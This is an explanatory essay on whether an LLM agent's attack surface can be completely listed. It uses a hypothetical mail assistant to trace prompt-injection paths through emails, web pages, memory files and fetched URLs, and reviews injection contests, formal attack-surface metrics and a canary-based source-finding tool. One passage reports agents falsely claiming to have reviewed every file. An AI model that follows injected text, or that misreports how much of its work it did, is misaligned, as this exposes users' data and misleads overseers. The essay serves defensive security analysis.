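# Can the attack surface of an LLM agent be listed completely?

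## What an agent's attack surface is and what a complete list would contain

An LLM agent is a large language model together with software that lets it act over several steps, such as looking something up, changing a file or sending a message, and choose each next step from the result. Engineers call that software the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which builds prompts, calls external tools and keeps track of state, among other tasks. An agent's attack surface is made up of the parts an adversary can use to send data into it or receive data from it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes the points where an attacker can try to cause an effect, which matters for a system built to act.

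Securing an agent usually starts with a list of its attack surface. Whether that list is complete depends on what kind of item it is meant to contain.

### How an agent runs

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software that runs the loop, assembles a text called the context from built-in instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details of the working environment and the user's request. The model takes the context as input and outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the context and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model outputs a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

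Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, put the loop into two equations:

$$T_i = M(C_i;\mathcal{T}), \qquad C_{i+1} = C_i \cup \mathrm{exec}(T_i;\mathcal{E})$$

In round $i$ the model $M$ reads the context $C_i$ and picks tool calls $T_i$ from the available tools $\mathcal{T}$. The harness executes them in the environment $\mathcal{E}$, and the results join the context for round $i+1$. Between the two equations the harness may check permissions or ask the user for approval. (The union sign simplifies a little. When a conversation grows too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter version.)

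The second equation worries security people because whatever a tool returns becomes part of what the model reads when it picks its next action. Anyone who can write text that a tool will fetch therefore has a chance to influence that action. Some text also persists after the conversation ends, because many agents keep memory files on disk and the harness loads them into every new session.

Prompt injection is an attack in which text that the agent was only meant to process, such as an email, steers the model as if it were an instruction. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them (David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, UK National Cyber Security Centre).

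Criminals already use it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing messages aimed at both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, reported in December on ReLeak, three similar methods for stealing data through Microsoft's assistant without the victim clicking anything.

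### A mail assistant with four tools

Suppose a mail assistant can read the user's mail, fetch a web page, save a memory and send mail. Its memory is a text file that the harness loads at the start of each session. The harness requires approval only when the assistant tries to email a new recipient.

In ordinary use, the user asks what a supplier wants. The model requests the supplier's latest email, and the harness fetches it. The email links to a price list, so the model requests and reads that page, saves a note that the user prefers quarterly invoices, and drafts a reply. Because the supplier is a known correspondent, the harness sends the reply without prompting for approval. By then the context contains text from two outside parties, and the memory file contains a sentence the model wrote after reading both.

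The assistant's channels, meaning the routes by which data enters or leaves, fit in a short table.

| Channel | Direction | Who can write to it or read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in instructions and tool descriptions | in | the vendor |
| The user's messages | in | the user |
| Mail that the assistant reads | in | anyone who has the user's address |
| Web pages that it fetches | in | the site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
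| Memory file | in and out | the model, after reading any of the above |
| Web addresses that it requests | out | the site's owner |
| Mail that it sends | out | the recipients |
| Answers and approval prompts | out | the user |

The row for requested web addresses is easy to forget because fetching a page looks like a way to bring data in. The request also sends the address to somebody's server, and the address can contain text from the user's mail. A stranger can therefore receive data from this assistant without any approval, which the approval rule seems meant to prevent.

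The table also depends on who the attacker is assumed to be. Li and colleagues assume that users, agent vendors and model providers are not malicious, so the vendor's and the user's own rows no longer count as ways in for an adversary. If the attacker were a dishonest employee who uses the assistant, the user's messages would be the first row to worry about.

### Channels, paths, contents and effects

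*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines the attack surface as the set of channels through which an attacker can reach an agent. A patient engineer with the source code could probably complete a list of these channels like the eight rows above. The list would be longer for a real harness, but still finite. Li and colleagues found 282 vulnerable context sources across twelve harnesses.

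A list of channels does not show the paths an attack can take from an entry to an action. A path can do harm even when every step on it is ordinary. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a maintenance document telling it to read a value from a local file and copy it into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address directory. Both steps are routine, but the value is the server's credential, and whoever controls that domain can now read it. In the mail assistant, a path might run from a web page to a saved memory and then, a week later, to an email to a colleague. A reviewer who approves the four tools one at a time will not see this path.

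An agent with four tools can take $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, possible paths through a run of ten calls, and the loop has no natural limit of ten. If no tool may appear twice, only 64 paths remain (4 of length one, 12 of length two, and 24 each of lengths three and four). A list of 64 is manageable, but it leaves out an attack that leaks a long document in pieces through repeated web requests. So a list of paths can be finite if whoever writes it first defines which sequences count as the same path.

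Even a short email has too many possible contents to list, though the number is finite. If an email is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible emails. Most of them are gibberish, so it is more useful to ask how many of the meaningful ones could work as attacks.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest against a simulated mail assistant whose only tool sent mail. Contestants could submit only the subject and body of an email, and in most levels the goal was to make the assistant send one fixed message to one fixed address. With only one input channel and one action to trigger, 839 people produced 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of these triggered the tool, and about 3,000 also got past the defences. One clustering method left 92,615 prompts ungrouped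 because they were too unlike the rest. Some of that variety comes from the rules, since the contest's second phase blocked close paraphrases of earlier entries. After the contest, the organisers had a language model write 500 new prompts based on techniques that had worked, and 90 of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

So no list of contents will ever be complete. A filter that blocks known bad phrases is one such list, and David C advises caution about these filters because an attacker can always rephrase.

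The remaining part of the list is the effects that the contents could cause. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, study an email and calendar assistant much like this one. They say an attacker could aim to steal data, send mail in the user's name, or delete or hide information. They also consider requiring approval for all emails except those to "safe" recipients, such as colleagues. This would stop an email from carrying secrets to an outsider, but not one that asks a colleague to approve a security-sensitive request or ignore an alert. The four-tool assistant has the same gap, because it writes to known recipients without asking.

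Effects are easier to list as categories than one by one. Zhang and colleagues sort 153 recorded attack chains into nine categories of effect, including data theft, destructive changes and corrupted memory. They describe this as coverage of their own collection, "not universal classification completeness", and rightly so, because the next attack may not fit any of the nine. A list of harmful tool calls would also miss some effects that leave the visible result unchanged. For example, Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack that changed the tone of retrieved documents, which raised the agent's token use by up to 194% without altering its final response.

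Any one of the four lists can be incomplete even if the others are complete. A vendor may know every channel of the mail assistant but not know that a web page can affect next week's mail through the memory file. Shahriar and colleagues note that an attack may enter at one point in the loop and become visible at another, so a defender who finds the entry point may still not know what to monitor.

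### Complete relative to a description

Even a list of channels can be no more complete than the description of the agent it is based on. The table above came from a description of the mail assistant that never mentioned error messages, so it has no row for them. Suppose that when delivery fails, the send tool passes the error message from the recipient's mail server back to the model. The owner of that server can then write text into the context through a channel missing from the table.

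This is the difference between absolute and relative completeness. Write $K(S)$ for the channels of the real system, $K(D)$ for the channels that appear in a stated description of it, and $L$ for the list. The list is complete relative to the description if

$$K(D) \subseteq L,$$

in other words, if nothing is missing from the list provided that the description is correct. To get from there to the real system one also needs $K(S) \subseteq K(D)$: the description must leave out no channel that exists. Anyone with the description can check the list against it. Whether the description matches the system is a question about code, configuration and the world, and it needs evidence of its own.

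The idea comes from Hoare logic, a set of rules for proving that a program meets its specification. *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019) explains that the rules cannot be complete outright because proofs about programs also depend on facts about the data, and no added proof system captures all of those facts. Stephen Cook took the true facts as given and showed that the rules are then complete, provided the language in which the facts are written meets a certain condition.

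Security engineers also make claims that hold only relative to a model. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind its proofs. The proof that secrets do not leak holds "only for the channels visible in the model", where the model is a formal description of the hardware. The developers know that this model is incomplete. It covers the kernel's storage channels but not timing channels, in which an observer learns a secret from how long an operation takes. They still think a full list of assumptions greatly reduces a sceptic's work, because the sceptic can examine a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety arguments, likewise finds that confidence in an argument's completeness relies on valid models of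 the system and its environment.

"We found no more" is a much weaker statement. It reports where a search stopped, and a search can stop because the surface has run out or because the budget has. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had an unusually large budget. In their contest 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. If the attacks had been running out, successes would have become rarer as the contest went on. Instead they rose roughly in line with attempts, for every model. (An earlier contest on a still larger scale, in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), had collected over 62,000 successes from about 1.8 million attempts.)

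This result is limited because many of the successes may be variations on a few tricks. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates, and contestants could reuse on one model what had worked on another. The organisers also fixed where the attack text went in each scenario, so nobody was looking for new channels and the steady rise is evidence only about contents. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), which presents a method for automatically generating test cases for agents' tool calls, likewise finds that a larger budget uncovers more of the unsafe cases, and accepts that absolute completeness cannot be achieved in practice.

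### Who relies on a coverage claim

A coverage claim is a statement of what somebody has listed or tested, for which system, against which adversary and by which method. Developers use such claims to decide where to put controls. If the mail assistant's developer leaves requested web addresses off the list, the approval rule for new recipients will seem sufficient, and nobody will add a control on web requests. Codex provides a real example of limited coverage. Bolin explains that its sandbox, which restricts what a command can access, applies only to the shell tool that Codex supplies, and that tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits. "The agent runs in a sandbox" would therefore be a false coverage claim for anyone who had added such a tool.

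Auditors now have to sign off on some claims made by AI agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review and recorded which ones they opened. Among the reviews that skipped at least one file, 52.8% explicitly claimed complete coverage and only 19.6% admitted the gap. More capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to present a partial reading as a full one. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) cites similar results, in which agents failed to read everything in 67.9% of runs and missed planted defects at roughly 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read it all. When an agent claims to have reviewed every file, an auditor should ask for the log of files it opened.

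Buyers are in the worst position because they often see only the vendor's claim. A vendor may truthfully report a good score on a well-known benchmark, and the buyer may assume that the score covers the whole product. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) placed three major attack benchmarks on a grid of 24 combinations of target and technique. Together, the benchmarks included attacks from six combinations, and no two benchmarks shared any, so a buyer can infer very little from a good score on one about how the product would handle the attacks in the others. David C tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. A buyer who believes such a claim will connect the assistant to mailboxes that a more doubtful buyer would have withheld, and the next successful injection will be able to reach all of that mail.

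## Drawing up the list with a formal attack surface metric

The table of eight channels came from going through the mail assistant's features one at a time, and it omits the delivery error because nobody thought of it. A definition precise enough to generate the list from a description of the system should give a more complete one. Security researchers developed such a definition for servers and operating systems in the 2000s, starting from an attempt to tell whether a new version of Windows was safer than the last.

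### Twenty features of Windows

In 2003 Michael Howard of Microsoft picked out 17 features of Windows that attackers often use, such as open network sockets and guest accounts. He gave each feature a weight, counted its instances on a running copy of Windows, and added up the weighted counts to get the Relative Attack Surface Quotient, or RASQ. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, added three features that let applications run scripts, for a total of 20. The weights came from expert judgement. An open socket counts for 1.0. A service, a program that runs in the background, counts for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it starts by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights.

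Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 as installed and 395.4 after an administrator followed Microsoft's security checklist. For Windows 2000, the score fell from 342.2 to 305.1. These drops are consistent with experience, since the Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down in this way.

Howard and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the total score. A system with many open sockets and no weak file permissions can score the same as one with no open sockets and many weak file permissions, so they advise comparing one feature at a time. They also advise against comparing Windows with Linux, because the features and the threats differ. They don't claim that their list of 20 features is complete, and they name several things it misses, including some of the ways programs exchange data.

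Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, describe applying Howard's method to four versions of Linux. Howard had no formal rule for what to list, so they collected the features named in public vulnerability bulletins and sorted them into 14 groups. He had no rule for the weights either, so they weighted all 14 equally. A list built this way contains only what people have already attacked. They wanted a rule that would also include features nobody had attacked yet, and that developers could apply without Howard's experience.

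### The definitions

Their rule starts by describing the program as an I/O automaton, a machine with a set of states and a set of actions that move it between them. Each action is either an input action, which the environment triggers, an output action, which the machine performs and the environment receives, or an internal action, which the environment cannot observe. When two automata run together, an output action of one and the input action of the same name in the other happen as a single step, which passes data from the first automaton to the second.

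The system under study, $s$, is one such automaton. Its environment is $E_s = \langle U, D, T\rangle$, where $U$ is the adversary, $D$ is a store of data such as files and cookies, and $T$ is the set of other systems that $s$ deals with. (Some letters now change meaning: $M$ will stand for methods, the functions in a program's code, and no longer for a language model.) The attack surface contains:

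- Direct entry points, which are input actions of $s$ that match an output action of $U$, $D$ or a system in $T$. A function that reads a configuration file qualifies, and so does one that calls another server and receives the reply.
- Indirect entry points, which are internal actions that receive data from another entry point. If a web server passes login details to its authentication module, the function that receives them there is an indirect entry point.
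- Direct and indirect exit points, which follow the same pattern in reverse. A function that writes to a log file is a direct exit point.
- Channels, such as sockets, through which outsiders connect to $s$.
- Untrusted data items, which are persistent items in $D$ that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. "Persistent" means that both $s$ and the adversary can see the item across different runs of $s$.

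The definition of indirect entry points is recursive. An internal action $m$ is one if there are an entry point $m_1$, direct or indirect, and a data item $d$ such that

$$m_1.\mathrm{post} \Rightarrow m.\mathrm{pre} \qquad\text{and}\qquad d \in \mathrm{Res}(m_1.\mathrm{post}) \cap \mathrm{Res}(m.\mathrm{pre}).$$

Here "pre" is the condition that must hold before an action can happen, "post" is the condition that holds afterwards, and Res is the set of data items and channels that appear in a condition. The formula means that finishing $m_1$ makes $m$ possible and that the same data item appears in both conditions.

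Manadhata and Wing write the attack surface as a triple, $\langle M, C, I\rangle$. Every entry or exit point, direct or indirect, belongs to $M$, while the channels make up $C$ and the untrusted data items make up $I$.

### Why nothing can be missing, by definition

The list is complete because of how Manadhata and Wing define an attack. They count any sequence of actions by $s$ and its whole environment, running together, as a potential attack on $s$ if it includes at least one input or output action of $s$. Such an action passes data to or from an outside party, so it is a direct entry or exit point and already belongs to $M$, even if nobody thought of the attack in advance.

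The list's completeness depends on a very broad notion of attack, under which a user who asks the mail assistant a harmless question has also carried out a potential attack. It also depends on the description, as it did for the table of channels. If whoever writes down $E_s$ forgets the recipient's mail server, the list again omits the delivery error. Manadhata and Wing name some attacks that do not fit the model at all: side channels, covert channels and attacks in which one user harms others, such as a fork bomb (a program that copies itself until the machine runs out of resources).

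Their main theorem compares two systems. System $A$ has a larger attack surface than system $B$ if each of its three sets contains the matching set of $B$ and at least one of them contains something more. In that case

$$\mathrm{attacks}(A) \supset \mathrm{attacks}(B),$$

provided that the attacker, the environment and the rest of the two systems are the same.

To see why, let $A$ be $B$ with one extra entry point $m$. Whatever $B$ can do, $A$ can do too, so every potential attack on $B$ is also a potential attack on $A$. The model assumes that each action can happen in at least one reachable state, so $A$ has some sequence of actions that includes $m$, and $B$ cannot produce that sequence. An extra channel leads back to the same case. Every channel appears in the precondition of some direct entry or exit point, and without the channel $B$ can never use that point. The argument for an extra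 data item is similar. (For a program that runs in a loop, both sets of attacks are infinite. The theorem shows that one contains the other, and gives no way to put a number on the difference.)

The "all else equal" condition rules out many changes that developers make. Suppose an early version of the mail assistant sent everything without asking, and the developer then added the approval prompt. The new version has an extra exit point for the prompt and an extra entry point for the user's answer, so its list is longer. But sending mail now has a stricter precondition, so all else is no longer equal and the theorem does not apply. Anyone who only counted items would conclude that the prompt had made the assistant less safe. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, similarly object that uninstalling security software reduces the attack surface without necessarily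 improving security.

### Weights, and four measured servers

The theorem also cannot rank two systems if each has something that the other lacks. For those cases Manadhata and Wing give every item a damage potential-effort ratio, written $der$, which is the harm an attacker could do with the item divided by the effort of gaining access to it. For a method, they estimate the harm from the privilege it runs with and the effort from the access rights its caller needs. The measurement is three sums:

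$$\Big\langle \sum_{m\in M} der(m),\ \sum_{c\in C} der(c),\ \sum_{d\in I} der(d)\Big\rangle$$

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) measured two FTP servers, which transfer files, and two IMAP servers, which give users access to their mail. They scored root privilege (full control of the machine) as 5, access without a login as 1, and access with a login as 3. Each method adds its privilege score divided by its access score to the total, so a method that runs as root adds 5 if anyone can call it without a login and 5/3 if it requires one.

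| Server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

A lower score is better. ProFTPD scores lower than Wu-FTPD on methods, which is consistent with its developers having written it from scratch to be more secure. Two of the paper's totals for methods are wrong. Its own counts and weights give 322.00 for ProFTPD and 473.67 for Courier. Neither correction changes a ranking, but the choice of weights can. ProFTPD scored 349.7 against Wu-FTPD's 444.6 with one set of weights, and 1,785.3 against 1,672.1 with another. The team recommends medium gaps between privilege levels so that both privilege and access rights affect the result. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking is right.

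Manadhata and Wing point out another weakness of the sums. A system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores worse than a system with a single entry point of ratio 999, although the first is intuitively safer. They answer that the metric is for comparing similar systems, where they do not expect such extremes. But agents do have such extremes, since a tool that can run any command on the user's computer is one item on the list and can do more damage than all the mail assistant's tools together.

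The lists measured for the servers, which were programs of 26,000 to 34,000 lines, were also incomplete, although the definition covers every entry point. Manadhata and colleagues found no tool that could trace data from one function to the next, so they identified only some of the indirect entry points of the IMAP servers and none for the FTP servers. They found channels and files by watching the servers run, which they acknowledge cannot guarantee completeness. Manadhata, Karabulut and Wing later built a tool to measure Java programs and used it on three versions of a component from the software company SAP (*Measuring the Attack Surfaces of SAP Business Applications*, 2008).

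The team's validation studies mostly concern the categories and the weights. In a survey of 20 experienced Linux administrators, 95% agreed with measuring methods, 95% with measuring channels and 85% with measuring data. About 70% agreed that the ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use an item. Only 45% thought that a channel's protocol indicates the possible damage, and 45% thought so of a data item's type. The team also turned 110 Microsoft security bulletins into 202 observations. All 202 mentioned a method, 170 a channel and 108 a data item. The result for methods was close to guaranteed, because a bulletin describes a fault in some piece of code. Microsoft's severity ratings rose with a method's privilege and fell as the required access rights rose, which supports the weights.

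Some evidence also suggests that reducing the attack surface helps. Manadhata and Wing found that most of the security patches they examined, in programs such as Firefox and ProFTPD, reduced the measured attack surface. The Sasser worm used an interface that was open to everyone in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had restricted that interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, which the worm did not affect. None of this evidence tests whether the list is complete, because bulletins, patches and worms all concern weaknesses already found.

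### The mail assistant's triple

Each action in the formal model must be an input, an output or internal, so fetching a web page becomes two actions, an output that requests the page and an input that receives it. The table assumes that the language model runs inside the system.

| Part of the triple | Items for the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| $M$, direct entry points | receive a user's message; receive mail; receive a web page; receive a delivery error; receive an approval answer; load the memory file; load the built-in instructions |
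| $M$, direct exit points | request mail; request a web page; send mail; save a memory; show an answer; show an approval prompt |
| $M$, indirect entry and exit points | assemble the context; run the model; extract the tool call from its output; check the recipient |
| $C$ | the chat window; the connection to the mail server; the connection to the web |
| $I$ | the instruction file and the memory file, on one reading of the definition |

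The list has 17 operations, three channels and up to two files. If another company hosts the model, running the model becomes two operations, sending the context out and receiving the output, and that company becomes part of the environment.

The exercise is worth doing. To apply the definition of a direct entry point, the engineer has to check what every outside system sends back, and so finds the delivery error. The engineer also lists the request for a web page as an exit. The method is harder to apply to the internal operations.

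### When almost every operation is an entry point

When a stranger's web page arrives, its text joins the context. The harness can then run the model on that context, so running the model is an indirect entry point. The model's output goes to the operation that extracts the tool call, and that operation passes the recipient's address to the check. The formal definition allows the shared piece of data to differ at each link, so all these operations count as indirect entry points even if the output repeats none of the page's words. An email, a delivery error or a saved memory starts the same chain. Because the context keeps growing, the page's text is still an input to the model several tool calls later.

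By the published counts, the login check in the FTP server ProFTPD separates 56 entry and exit points that strangers can use from 51 that require an account. The mail assistant has no such division once the model has run, because the user's request and the stranger's page lead to the same internal operations. All four tools also act with the rights of the same user, and a stranger needs no account to send an email or publish a page. Most of the ratios used as weights are therefore equal, and the weighted sum is little better than a count.

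A list of every internal operation is complete for that part of the system, but a developer cannot use it to decide where to put a control. Listing the direct entry points is still useful because different people can write to each one. The internal part of the list would become informative again in designs that keep untrusted text away from the step that chooses actions.

Researchers have tried to rank the parts of ordinary programs with random walks, which follow randomly chosen paths through a program. CPS-VO's *Attack Surface and Defense-in-Depth Metrics* (2015), a progress note from one such project, reports that this improved the team's predictions. A random walk through an agent would need probabilities for the model's choices, which an attacker tries to change.

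### A memory file that the adversary cannot see

Suppose the memory file is on the user's disk and no outsider can open it, but an adversary uses a web page to get the model to save a note with false bank details for a supplier. The file now carries the adversary's text into every later session, so it should be in $I$.

Read literally, the definition excludes this file, because an untrusted data item must be persistent and a persistent item must be visible to both the system and the adversary. This adversary can influence the file without seeing it. Manadhata and Wing had in mind shared files that the adversary writes to and the program later reads, but here the program itself writes the file.

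Another passage of the same chapter supports the opposite reading, in which the memory file counts. Manadhata and Wing give the adversary a variable for every item in the data store, along with the actions to read and write that item. No stored file is private on this reading, and their model cannot represent a file that the adversary cannot open. The 2007 measurements were closer to this reading, because Manadhata and colleagues included files that only root can access and gave them the lowest weight.

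The gap affects $I$ but not $M$. On either reading, loading the memory file is a direct entry point and saving to it is a direct exit point, because $M$ requires only that the data store have a matching action. But a defender would use $I$ to decide which stored files to inspect, and an engineer who follows the literal wording would not find the memory file there.

The problem is worse if the engineer treats the file as part of the assistant's internal state. Loading the file is then an internal action, and the saved note makes that action an indirect entry point only if finishing the save makes loading possible. It does not, because the file is not loaded until the next session starts, so the description omits the link from the web page to next week's email.

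A repair has to go by who can influence a file instead of who can see it. Write $e \rightsquigarrow d$ if data that arrives at entry point $e$ can affect what the system writes to $d$, and let $M_U$ be the entry points that can receive text from the adversary. Then the repaired set is

$$I' = I \cup \{\, d \in D : s \text{ reads } d, \text{ and } e \rightsquigarrow d \text{ for some } e \in M_U \,\}.$$

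Loading any file in $I'$ then also counts as a member of $M_U$, because a corrupted memory can lead the model to write a second file. The engineer repeats the step until no new file appears.

This requires knowing who can write to each entry point, which the original model does not record because it has a single adversary with no stated limits. It also requires deciding when $e \rightsquigarrow d$ holds. When the data passes through a language model, it is safest to assume that it always holds, for the same reason that almost every internal operation became an entry point. Every file that the language model can write and the harness can load again then belongs in $I'$. The mail assistant has one such file, but for a coding agent this could include every file in the project.

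### Tools that arrive during a run

An I/O automaton has a fixed set of actions, but many agents let users connect a new tool in the middle of a task, and some agents can install tools themselves. If the mail assistant gains a calendar tool on Wednesday, the triple drawn up on Tuesday no longer describes it. The theorem covers the case where a tool is added and nothing else changes, so Wednesday's assistant is open to strictly more potential attacks.

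Howard and colleagues had already encountered a milder version of this problem, because a RASQ score applies to only one configuration. A system that scores well can become as insecure as the system it was compared with once its owner turns on more features. Manadhata and colleagues could find all the open channels of their four servers only because those servers opened them at startup. They did not expect more complex software to do the same.

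It seems better to recompute the triple after every change, and to tie each coverage claim to a named set of tools, than to keep the set of actions fixed by modeling a single action, "call a tool", with the tool's name as data. The single-action list would look the same whether the assistant had four tools or four hundred, which defeats its purpose. If the model can install tools, the coverage claim would also have to state which tools the harness will accept, because an adversary's text could extend the list after somebody has signed it off.

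### A new model, the same triple

Replacing the assistant's language model does not change the triple, because the operations, channels and files stay the same. It can still change the risk a great deal, since the prompts written after the email contest succeeded far more often against one model than another.

Manadhata and Wing left such differences out on purpose. They start from a formula for risk, $\sum p(m)\,der(m)$, where $p(m)$ is the probability that method $m$ has an exploitable vulnerability. They set $p(m)$ to 1 for every method because nobody can estimate it well. This is the right choice for drawing up a list, because the web page is a way in whichever model reads it, but it works badly for comparing two versions of an agent, since the model may be the only thing that has changed. A developer could replace $p(m)$ with a measured rate of successful attacks. The result would then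 depend on which attacks the developer had tried, and Manadhata and Wing wanted a metric that did not depend on known weaknesses.

### Used surfaces and rival definitions

Later researchers asked whether the whole surface is worth measuring. In *Some vulnerabilities are different than others*, Nayak, Marino and colleagues (2014) note that attackers never exploit some vulnerabilities, and propose looking at the "exercised" attack surface, the part that real attacks have used. Dumitraș (2014), a co-author, saw signs that criminals were running short of working exploits. In 2013 the author of one criminal toolkit had advertised a $100,000 budget for new ones. Pendleton and colleagues object that attackers may later use parts of the surface that nobody has used so far. This objection is stronger for agents, because working attacks on them are not scarce, as the email contest showed.

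Researchers do not agree on what "attack surface" means. *Attack Surface Definitions*, a literature review by Theisen, Munaiah and Williams, found that 71% of papers neither defined the term nor cited a definition. Some of the definitions it did find concerned paths through a system, while others concerned lists of features or exposed vulnerabilities. The review recommends returning to the dimensions that Howard, Pincus and Wing used: targets and enablers, channels, and access rights. A buyer who reads that a vendor has "mapped the attack surface" should therefore ask which definition the vendor used, because a full list of channels is a much smaller achievement than a full list of paths.

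In *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021) worked from examples instead of a definition. They read 810 vulnerability reports and 634 descriptions of common weaknesses, and named every kind of entry point, target and mechanism they identified. They found 254 components that were new to the literature. Earlier studies had covered only 6.7% of the source-code-level components they found.

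This is consistent with the claim that $M$ is complete, because a file upload box and a chat component both receive data from outside and the definition therefore already covers them. But it does suggest that the definition alone gives little help in recognising entry points in real code. The catalogue is more practical, but like Howard's list it comes from weaknesses already described, and its vulnerability reports end in 2020, before LLM agents were in common use.

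Some recent work on agents overlaps with parts of the triple. The channels in Shahriar and colleagues' definition are roughly $C$, while the context sources that Li and colleagues counted are closer to the direct entry points and the stored items they read. An engineer with the harness's code can check those items one by one without predicting what the model will do with the text.

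## Finding every source of text that reaches the model

The harness assembles everything the model reads, so each source of that text leaves some trace in the harness's code. An engineer with the code can look for sources there instead of guessing them from the agent's features. The engineer first reads the code and lists each route into the context, then plants a random string in each suspected source and checks whether it appears in the request the harness sends to the model.

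Li and colleagues built a tool called CORA that automates both steps, and ran it on their twelve harnesses. They also listed the sources by hand for two of the harnesses, and CORA found about nine in ten of those sources.

### Content, role and scope

Li and colleagues describe a context source as a triple:

$$S_k = (s_k, \rho_k, \sigma_k)$$

The content $s_k$ is the text the source contributes. The role $\rho_k$ is a label that the harness attaches to the text to indicate how much authority the text has. OpenAI's five roles, from most to least authority, are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Vendors train their models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict. The scope $\sigma_k$ is whether the text applies to all of a user's projects, one project or a single session.

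Role and scope help a defender decide which entry points to examine first. A file that the harness loads in the system role in every session deserves more attention than a tool result that disappears when the session ends. Role also depends on the harness, since a project's memory file enters in the user role in Codex and Claude Code but in the system role in six of the other harnesses.

Suppose the code of the mail assistant shows that, at the start of each session, the harness also loads the subject lines of the five newest emails so that the model knows what has arrived. (Some coding agents do something similar with a project's recent history.) The inventory then looks like this:

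| Source | Role | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in instructions and tool descriptions | system | all sessions |
| Memory file | system | all sessions |
| Subject lines of the five newest emails | system | one session |
| The user's messages | user | one session |
| Mail, web pages and delivery errors returned by tools | tool | one session |

Someone checking the earlier table of channels would have missed the subject lines, because the table already had a row for mail. A stranger's email can now enter the context twice. Its subject arrives in the system role before the user has asked for anything, and its body arrives in the tool role if the assistant opens the message.

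### Reading the code

CORA gives the harness's code to a language model agent, which follows a fixed procedure. The agent finds where the program starts and where its main loop is. It then marks where start-up ends and the harness begins to process the user's first message, so that it can tell text loaded at launch from text that arrives later. Next, it lists every source of text and each place the source can load from. A memory file that can be in either of two folders counts as two sources if the folder determines the scope. Finally, the agent records the tags that the harness wraps around each piece of text.

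An engineer working by hand may find it easier to trace the text backwards from the function that sends the request to the model. The engineer finds the code that could have supplied each part of the request, then the code that supplied that, and stops on reaching either fixed text or something outside the program, such as a file or a network connection. In the mail assistant, this search would reach the subject lines through the function that writes the opening instructions.

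### Planting a marker

A language model can report a source that does not exist or assign the wrong role to a real one, so CORA tests each reported source. It modifies the harness to record each request and runs the harness in an isolated container. For each source, a language model writes a recipe for creating it, such as a file with a certain name in a certain folder. An ordinary program then generates a random string, called a canary, inserts it into the source and searches the recorded request for it. The language model never sees the canary, so it cannot fake a match.

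The canary's position in the request shows the source's role. To find the source's scope, CORA launches the harness twice in the same project and once in a different folder. If the canary appears all three times, the source applies to all of the user's projects. If it appears only in the two launches from the project, the source belongs to that project. If it appears only in the first launch, or changes between launches, the source lasts for one session.

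A match is very strong evidence that the source reaches the model, but a missing canary is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The harness may load the file only when the user turns on some feature, or it may summarise a long page and drop the canary. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026), which describes a similar test for tools that outside servers provide, also treats an exact match with a canary from a file or environment variable as strong evidence. It counts network activity only as a sign that data may have moved, unless the planted text appears where the model can read it.

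The test also cannot find a source that nobody listed. To find one, an engineer could try to match every passage in the recorded requests to a source on the list. Any passage without a match would reveal a missing source, but only if the harness loaded that source during the recorded run.

### What CORA found in twelve harnesses

CORA identified 463 sources by reading the code. It filtered out 161 because an attacker could not freely control their contents, which left 302 to test. The canary test confirmed 282 of these, and CORA could not build a working test environment for the other 20.

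The number of confirmed sources ranged from 15 in Claude Code to 41 in OpenClaw, with an average of 23.5. Almost two thirds (183) enter in the system role. Memory and instruction files, which most people would probably list first, account for only 68. Another 79 come from third-party components, 97 from configuration files, and 38 from the environment or from text the harness generates as it runs. These last two groups contain nearly half the sources, and Li and colleagues describe them as often specific to one harness and opaque to its users.

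Many of the 161 filtered sources are built-in instructions, which an outsider cannot change but a dishonest vendor could. Others can carry only a short value. By Manadhata and Wing's definition, the operation that loads such a value is still an entry point if the value comes from outside.

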